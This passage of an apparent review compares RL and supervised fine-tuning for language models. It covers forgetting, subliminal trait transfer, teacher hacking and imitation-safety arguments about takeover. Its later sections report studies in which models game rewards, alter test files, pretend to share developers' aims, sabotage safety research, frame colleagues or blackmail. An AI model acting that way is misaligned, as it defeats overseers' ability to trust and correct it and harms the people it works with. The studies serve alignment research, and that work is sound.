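Repeating the correct attempts three times used nearly as much computation as one pass through all 138,000 but worked less well outside mathematics. In an apparently conflicting experiment by Ren and colleagues, eight passes through 2,500 examples clearly beat one pass through 20,000. The two findings may be compatible, because Hou and colleagues' full dataset already includes each question several times, with a different solution each time.

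Hou and colleagues think the extra attempts help by including methods that the model rarely uses. When they had another model label the methods in the solutions, eight solutions per question covered 132 of 138 methods, while one solution per question covered 101. They also prove, for a very simple model, that RL learns all correct methods equally while SFT neglects rare ones. But the proof assumes that the model starts with no preference among the methods, and real models have preferences that RL can strengthen.

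A problem with answer format may exaggerate the gaps in the table. The student trained on one solution per question from the larger model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, where guessing would give about 10%. It probably failed to state its answers in the form the test required. Without MMLU-Pro and a variant of it, RL's lead over this student shrinks from 8.9 points to 3.0.

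The choice of questions can also affect transfer. Hou and colleagues found that SFT did better outside mathematics when they dropped the questions that RL never solved. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied models that handle images. They attribute part of RL's advantage to an automatic focus on questions of medium difficulty, and propose filtering SFT data to match. But similar filtering did not help in Chaudhry's experiment.

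### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares how much old skill models lose when they learn a new task through SFT or RL. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. For each task, SFT and RL used the same prompts. The researchers tried dozens of settings for both methods and compared models that had reached the same level of success on the new task. Models trained with RL kept nearly all of their old skill, while those trained with SFT lost a good deal, especially when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses in other skills.

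They found that KL(S₀‖S), the divergence between the starting model S₀ and the trained model S on prompts from the new task, predicted forgetting better than the size or sparsity of the parameter changes. A developer can therefore estimate forgetting without testing every old skill.

One experiment studied this with a small image network, which could be trained to completion. The network first learned to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. It was then trained only on digits, with any even digit counted as a correct answer for a picture of an even digit. Many different policies do this task perfectly, and some can be much further from the starting model than others.

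Suppose the starting model, given a picture of a 4, answers "4" with probability 0.5, "0" and "2" with 0.1 each, "6" and "8" with 0.05 each, and an odd digit with 0.2. The table compares three policies that are always right. It uses the reverse divergence, KL(S‖S₀), because KL(S₀‖S) is infinite for a policy that never gives an answer the starting model sometimes gives.

| Policy for this picture | KL(S‖S₀) |
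|---|---|
| Starting model restricted to even digits | 0.22 |
| Always "4" | 0.69 |
| Always "0" | 2.30 |

SFT moves the network towards whichever labels the examples contain, so if someone has labelled every even digit "0", the network ends up at the last row. RL rewards any even digit but most strongly reinforces the answers the network already gives often, so here the network would end up somewhere between the first two rows. RL can therefore stay close to the starting model without a KL penalty, and Shenfeld and colleagues used none.

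In the digit experiment, a curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and the same curve fitted both RL and SFT. For the language models, the figure was 71%. The researchers then calculated the correct labels closest to the starting model. The network forgot less when trained on these labels with SFT than when trained with RL. In another test, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model gave the same balance of new and old skills as RL.

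These results suggest that the outputs a model learns to produce matter more than the training method. They don't settle whether RL's advantage comes from training on the model's own text or from learning from its failed attempts. Lai and colleagues attribute it to the failed attempts. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with a form of RL that ignores wrong attempts, which amounts to filtered SFT with fresh attempts at every step. Models trained this way also stayed close to the starting model and kept old skills better than models trained on fixed texts. According to Hou and colleagues, *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) likewise attributes reduced forgetting to on-policy data.

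Distance from the starting model probably doesn't fully explain forgetting. In Ren and colleagues' long SFT runs, instruction-following fell sharply and then recovered to above its starting level. The model had most likely not moved back towards its starting point, so the recovery doesn't fit a rule that more distance always means more forgetting. The rule also concerns where training ends, but the updates along the way can do damage too. SFT on a model's own samples should ideally leave it unchanged, yet it made Thinking Machines' model worse at following instructions. On-policy distillation can restore lost skills, however.

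Some losses can also remain after long SFT, such as a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Ren and colleagues gave their 14-billion-parameter model harmful requests before and after training on the mathematics solutions. It fully complied with 20.0% of them before training and 53.7% after. When trained on the same solutions without the long reasoning, it fully complied with 23.3%. The model trained on long reasoning often began with a warning, then justified answering, for example by treating the request as educational.

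Yu and colleagues' 2026 survey describes several more recent methods that try to keep SFT closer to the starting model. Some add a KL penalty or stop updates that would move the model too far. Others change the examples, replacing expert solutions with the model's own correct ones or having a stronger teacher correct only the faulty steps in the model's attempts. When Lin and colleagues added such penalties to SFT, the students coped better with changed instructions, but not as well as students trained on varied prompts, and they sometimes did slightly worse on the original task.

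### How much the objective explains

Hou and colleagues' table allows a rough breakdown of RL's advantage in transfer. SFT on one solution per question from the larger model scored 8.9 points below RL. Switching to the RL-trained student's solutions closed 3.8 points of that gap, and then matching the number of attempts closed another 5.0. In the opposite order, matching the attempts closed 1.8 points and switching the source closed 7.0. The source of the data therefore accounts for 3.8 to 7.0 points and the unequal number of attempts for 1.8 to 5.0. Either order leaves 0.1 points for the training objective, well within the margin of error. The breakdown is specific to this experiment, and the problem with MMLU-Pro may inflate the shares for data source and number of attempts.

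On Qwen3-8B-Base, with equal numbers of attempts, RL scored 2.8 points higher than SFT on the larger model's data. Changing the source of the SFT data closed 2.4 points of that gap. There is no similar breakdown for forgetting, but Shenfeld and colleagues' result suggests that the data source matters there too, since SFT on an RL-trained model's outputs preserved old skills as well as RL did.

The training objective still matters for producing the data. In these experiments, SFT matched RL by using solutions that RL had found, and the count of attempts leaves out the work of finding them. RL seems to be good at finding correct solutions close to what the student already does, and the student can then learn them through SFT. In the digit experiment, the researchers could calculate such solutions directly, but only because they knew every correct answer and the starting model's probability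 for each.

Supervised distillation normally uses a stronger model's solutions, so a developer cannot change the source of the solutions without changing the method. With equal attempts, Hou and colleagues' student still scored 7.1 points below RL when it learned only from the larger model. Ren and colleagues' student, which was twice as large and trained for eight passes on long, correct solutions, scored higher than RL on every reasoning test.

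## Which flaws each method passes on or creates

A student fine-tuned on a teacher's outputs can inherit the teacher's flaws, such as a tendency to leave long solutions unfinished. Training on reward can instead teach the student bad behaviour that scores well, such as bluffing when a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know".

### What an imitator would never do

The safety case for copying starts from Christiano's observation that a perfect copy never does anything its user would not do. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this idea to human extinction. They argue that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people with such control would let humanity die out. An AI system that did both would be easy to tell apart from a person, so a highly capable imitator of people, which is hard to distinguish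 from one, would very probably do neither.

Students copy their teachers imperfectly, and supervised training does little to prevent rare misbehaviour. Suppose a student matches its teacher except that 1% of its responses do something harmful that the teacher never does. Its forward KL is only log(1/0.99), about 0.01 nats, because the loss is computed only on the teacher's responses. Its reverse KL would be infinite. Over a million uses, this student would do harm about 10,000 times, which might be tolerable in a mathematics tutor but not in a system that can delete a company's files.

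Cohen and Hutter's conclusion about extinction is less fragile, since random slips are very unlikely to add up to a plan for taking over the world. Something inside the imitator would have to do the planning. In a 2019 post, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger argued that this could happen. A good imitator of human decisions has to approximate the planning behind them, but it probably won't learn that planning exactly. For example, a person may plan only a limited time ahead, while the imitator learns to plan with no limit. Such a planner might seek power or resources the person would never want. Krueger was quite unsure how much this matters, and noted that small errors in imitation may be harmless and that developers could try to rule out models that plan.

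Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit all its training data, and that people, even when working very carefully, never do anything like seize control of the world to make sure a task succeeds. A model that treated people as perfect planners in a few situations and as ordinary people everywhere else would be needlessly complicated. This seems right when the data include cases where the two kinds of planning lead to different text. But if every recorded task takes an afternoon, a planner that looks one week ahead and a planner with no limit might write the same text, and the training loss could not distinguish them.

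Cohen and Hutter also discuss a worry adapted from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, that an agent with its own goals could form inside the network. It would imitate people well during training to preserve its goals, then pursue them after deployment. Cohen and Hutter answer that during training the agent's only useful job would be to approve the output of whatever part of the network does the imitating. A component that always approves wastes capacity, so training would tend to replace it with something more useful. They acknowledge that this argument is not conclusive.

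Their argument also depends on the teacher being a person. In supervised distillation the teacher is another model, often one trained on reward, and the history of human behaviour is weak evidence of what a student might copy from such a teacher.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A developer might hope to remove a teacher's bad habits by filtering its texts. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a trait can survive very strict filtering, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the design:

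1. A system prompt, which is a standing instruction at the start of a conversation, tells the teacher that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues short lists of numbers.
3. Software discards every response that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. A student that starts from the same base model as the teacher trains on the remaining lists by SFT, without seeing the system prompt.

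The student often ends up favouring owls too. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) repeated the experiment with cats and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Before training, the model chose "cat" in 3.1% of its responses. A student trained on numbers from a teacher biased towards cats chose it in 91.1%, compared with 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The preference therefore came from the teacher's bias, not from training on numbers alone.

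One explanation, which Feng and colleagues credit to Zur and colleagues, is that a model's parameters link unrelated tokens. Making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely, and a student that learns to write those numbers may also develop a stronger preference for owls. This would explain why the effect is strongest when teacher and student share a base model, since a different model would link different tokens. Later experiments found weak transfer between different base models, although Cloud and colleagues had thought a shared one was necessary.

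Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Many of the experiments used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes a model's parameters and trains a small add-on. The add-on's *rank* limits how many independent directions of change it can make. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that transfer was strongest at middle ranks and vanished when they trained all the parameters. Transfer also depended on context. In one test, a student trained with Qwen's usual system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its responses under the same prompt, but in 12.9% without it. The rate before training was 8.9%.

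Feng and colleagues disputed part of this in November 2026. Using the best learning rate for each rank, they found that transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and fell steadily as rank rose. After training on 25,800 lists of numbers, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. The effect isn't limited to LoRA, however, because full fine-tuning also transferred the preference given far more data, and high-rank students picked it up when the researchers penalised large changes to their weights. Feng and colleagues suspect that restricting weight changes favours simple solutions, and that the teacher's preference is a simple way to account for its numbers. This is a problem for developers, who often use penalties and small add-ons to reduce forgetting.

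So far the evidence is mostly about simple preferences. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and no meaningful transfer of a more complex bias, the claim that AI is superior to humans.

A biased model may pass its bias to a student even if it only judges responses, unlike an answer key, which has no such preferences to pass on. Feng and colleagues also studied a method in which the teacher only selects pairs of responses from an existing dataset. It keeps the pairs where its biased system prompt most increases its preference for the better-rated response. A student trained on these pairs with DPO can acquire the bias. Because the selection rule is designed to transfer the bias, the result is little guide to how often an ordinary judge would pass one on.

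### Closer to the teacher, further from the goal

A teacher is usually an imperfect model of what its developers want. Suppose an ideal writer would open 50% of summaries with a date, while the teacher does so 70% of the time and the student 20%. As the student's rate rises to 70%, it gets steadily closer to the teacher's, but after 50% it moves away from the ideal writer's.

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, looked for this pattern in real models. They used a 3-billion-parameter model as an "oracle" and treated its responses as correct by definition. They first trained an 800-million-parameter teacher and a 250-million-parameter student on 25,000 of the oracle's summaries. They then trained the student to match the teacher's token probabilities, making 50 passes through 200,000 of the teacher's own summaries.

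On new prompts, the student kept getting closer to the teacher, but its distance from the oracle fell at first and later rose. The researchers call this *teacher hacking*. It differs from ordinary overfitting, in which the student would stop getting closer to the teacher on new prompts.

Using new responses for each pass prevented the rise, whether the teacher or the student wrote them, so variety in the data seems to have mattered more than who produced it. For a fixed total number of responses, many prompts with one response each worked better than fewer prompts with several. Adding second and third responses to every prompt also helped. Training for only one to three passes did no harm.

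The date example cannot explain why fresh responses help, because a student trained on them would still end up at 70%. Reusing the same texts must add some error. The study also used small models of an older design and measured distance from the oracle, not success at a task. Ren and colleagues' student was still gaining accuracy after eight passes through fixed solutions, so the point at which repetition starts to hurt probably varies widely.

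A developer normally has no oracle, but Tiapkin and colleagues suggest a warning sign in the student's distance from the teacher, plotted against training time on logarithmic scales. The distance fell along a straight line with fresh data, but with fixed data it left that line at about the time teacher hacking began.

### Rewards that pay for the wrong thing

Reward has a similar weakness, since a scorer is also an imperfect stand-in for what developers want. *Countdown-Code* (2026) counts an attempt as reward hacking if it earns the training reward but fails the true standard. In its version of the number game Countdown, the model can alter the file that tests its solution. Training rewards the model for passing the tests, while the true standard is whether the arithmetic is right. When the reward comes from an ordinary mathematics answer key, it nearly matches the true standard.

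RL is good at finding flaws in the reward because it tries many things and reinforces whatever scores well. If a student exploits a flaw by chance once in 100,000 attempts, it will do so about ten times in a million, and each success makes the next more likely. Training a student to copy its teacher doesn't reinforce using the flaw more often than the teacher does.

Wei Dai objected to using RL in iterated amplification, where an overseer scores the student's answers. Wei Dai argued that, with enough computation, RL will eventually find any flaw in the overseer's judgment and train the student to exploit it. Systems of the time had probably avoided this only because they trained with limited computation. A flawless overseer also seemed much harder to build than the overseer imitation needs, which only has to do the task.

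Christiano replied that developers could keep the student close to a policy that tries to imitate the overseer, either with a KL penalty or through the scheme in which the overseer and the AI system meet halfway. Christiano considered both solutions tricky but maybe helpful. More importantly, Christiano argued that developers have to fix the flaws in the scoring anyway. A competitive system needs to search many possible actions for the one that scores highest, even after training, and the groups of models in amplification also optimise. A student that imitates such a group would still depend on a search that could exploit those flaws.

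Wei Dai answered that this kind of search is likely to be safer when the overseer runs it. The overseer knows the situation, so it can decide how many candidates to consider and steer away from ones that might trigger a flaw. RL searches blindly, within limits its designers set in advance for every situation. Christiano's main hope was *security amplification*, a proposal for making a group of overseers harder to exploit than its members. Christiano said it would remove flaws that came from the human overseer but not ones the learning process introduced.

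### How well a penalty protects

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty provides a test of Christiano's first reply. Suppose the student can't solve a problem honestly, but the problem has one exploit, which earns a reward of 1. If the penalty's reference policy, S₀, uses the exploit with a small probability p, the best policy uses it with odds of about p × e^(1/β).

| Strength of penalty, β | Exploit's share if S₀ uses it once in 100,000 attempts | Exploit's share if S₀ uses it once in a trillion |
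|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.007% | Below 0.001% |
| 0.1 | 18% | Below 0.001% |
| 0.05 | 99.98% | 0.05% |

If the student already solves a problem honestly 60% of the time, the exploit's share would stay at about 0.002% for all three values of β in the middle column, because honest solutions earn the same reward as the exploit. The danger is greatest on tasks that are too hard for the student or have faulty tests. In practice, a habit learned on those tasks could spread to others, because the student uses the same parameters for all tasks.

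The last two columns can represent an imitator and the person it imitates. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that staying close to a learned imitator is a weaker safeguard than staying close to the trusted person. An imitator with limited data cannot rule out every strange action that the person would never take, and RL can exploit those it doesn't rule out. The paper proposes a "pessimistic" imitator, which gives an action little probability if the person might never take it. With enough pessimism, a penalty based on this imitator restrains the student at least as strongly as one based on the person. But there may be no policy that stays close to such a pessimistic imitator, and the system may have to keep asking people for help.

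Demonstrations can also reduce reward hacking in RL when part of the reward is learned from them. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) tested this in the *Countdown-Code* environment. A student trained with RL on the flawed reward alone quickly learned to exploit it. Adding a second reward, learned from demonstrations, made the student nearly as accurate as one trained on the true standard. It also seldom hacked, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained hacks. The paper cautions that this works only when the demonstrations show mostly good behaviour.

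Christiano's other reply requires repairing the scorer, which can take more than one repair. Developers often score open-ended answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that a model checks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates two ways this fails. The model may judge that an answer meets a criterion when stronger graders disagree. Or the rubric itself may be flawed, in which case a better grader does not help, because even a strong grader using that rubric favours answers that judges without it consider worse.

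### When reward hacking spreads

Earning a few undeserved points on a coding test does little harm by itself, but the habit may change how a model behaves elsewhere. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when narrow training makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes such a case, which Anthropic reported in 2025. Anthropic's researchers trained models by RL on coding tasks with exploitable tests. The models that learned to hack also pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. The tasks came from Anthropic's real training environments, but the researchers had told the models about the available hacks, either in prompts or through invented documents added to their earlier training. The best remedy was *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model in its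 training prompts that hacking is acceptable for this task. The model still learns to hack, but it no longer learns to break rules, which seems to prevent the other harmful behavior.

Attempts to repeat the result on open models in 2026 have had mixed success. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that models learned to hack consistently but misbehaved much less consistently elsewhere. Models that first trained on documents about the hacks and then learned to hack misbehaved in 5.7% to 12.8% of cases, averaged over six tests. Much of this came from one scenario, in which the model has a chance to frame a human colleague. A 7-billion-parameter model did so 65% of the time after one training run and 39% after another that differed only in its random seed. Some of the misbehaviour predated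 RL, because training on the documents alone had made two of the four models behave worse.

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, left out the documents and let two large open models discover the hacks. The models often hacked, even on some new kinds of task, but scored close to zero on the same six tests of wider misbehaviour. They did no worse on these tests when they had been told in the prompt that hacking was completely unacceptable. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of tricks rather than a general disposition, but caution that nearly all their tasks involved software and that longer training might have had a stronger effect.

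In September 2026, Jose and Stastny found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model clearly became more misaligned as it learned to hack. They trained it on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that honest solutions would usually fail, and put hints about the hacks in the prompt. With inoculation prompting, misalignment stayed about as low as in models that never learned to hack, although Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues had seen no measurable benefit from this remedy.

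These results suggest that how a model learns about the hacks affects whether misbehaviour spreads. It spread in the studies where the models were told about the hacks, but hardly at all in the one where they had to find the hacks themselves. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that documents about reward hacking may teach a model to treat it as a single trait of a malicious character. However, misbehaviour spread in Jose and Stastny's model with only hints in a prompt. The choice of model may explain some of the difference between the studies, since GPT-OSS-120B, one of Yudelson and Ivanov's two models, had also shown little wider misbehaviour in Golechha and colleagues' tests, even with hints.

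### Supervised examples can spread bad behaviour too

Narrow training can have broad effects even without RL. Yudelson and Ivanov's two models became broadly misaligned after SFT on insecure code, but stayed well behaved elsewhere when they learned to hack through RL. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a similar contrast. SFT on bad advice about a single subject, such as car maintenance, made GPT-4o misbehave broadly, while SFT on good advice did not. Models that hacked rewards on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

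SFT can also pass on reward hacking. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes an experiment with nearly 9,000 invented tasks. Some had a scoring rule that the model could exploit, while in the rest honest behaviour earned the highest score. Exploiting the rule did minor harm in some tasks, such as a bad weather forecast that leaves someone out in the rain, and serious harm in others, such as a forged eviction notice. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on examples of hacking in the minor-harm tasks raised its rate of successful hacking on the serious-harm tasks from 28% to 78%.

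The tasks were similar in structure, so the model may have learned to recognise the format. But it learned only by copying examples and was never rewarded for its own attempts, so a developer who distils a teacher that hacks could pass on the habit without running RL. RL can also create the habit when nobody has supplied examples of it.

The damage done by supervised fine-tuning can be easy to reverse. In the GPT-4o study, about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused.

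### Which examples carried good behaviour further

If training on narrow bad examples can affect a model's behavior more broadly, training on good ones might too. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which an AI system can pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases. The researchers then fine-tuned it on different sets of examples.

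| Training examples | Size in tokens | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Right choices in similar dilemmas | About 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemma, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of these | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the examples in the second row helped little, even though each one shows the right choice in a situation much like the test. Adding the reasons for those choices helped far more. The advice examples worked as well as the largest set while using one twenty-eighth as much text, even though they show a user, rather than the AI system, deciding what to do. They also gave the best result on a separate, broader test of misbehaviour.

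To get the ethical reasoning, the researchers added instructions to the model's system prompt when it wrote the examples, then removed those instructions before training. Subliminal learning also uses a prompted teacher and a student from the same base model, but here anyone can see the intended trait in the text. The quality of that text mattered a great deal for the advice examples. When the researchers skipped a final step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the trained model made unethical choices 19% of the time.

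Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about Claude's values and on stories about well-behaved AI systems. With a large set of these, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, the benefits of such documents and of good supervised examples lasted through later RL on harmlessness tasks.

However, that RL rewarded good behaviour, and the researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in tasks that encourage it. Jose and Stastny tested RL that did encourage hacking. They first trained their Llama model on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses, hoping that it would then learn to hack without becoming misaligned. The model expressed this view when questioned and defended it in debate. After RL on the faulty tests, it was more misaligned than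 models that had not been trained on the documents.
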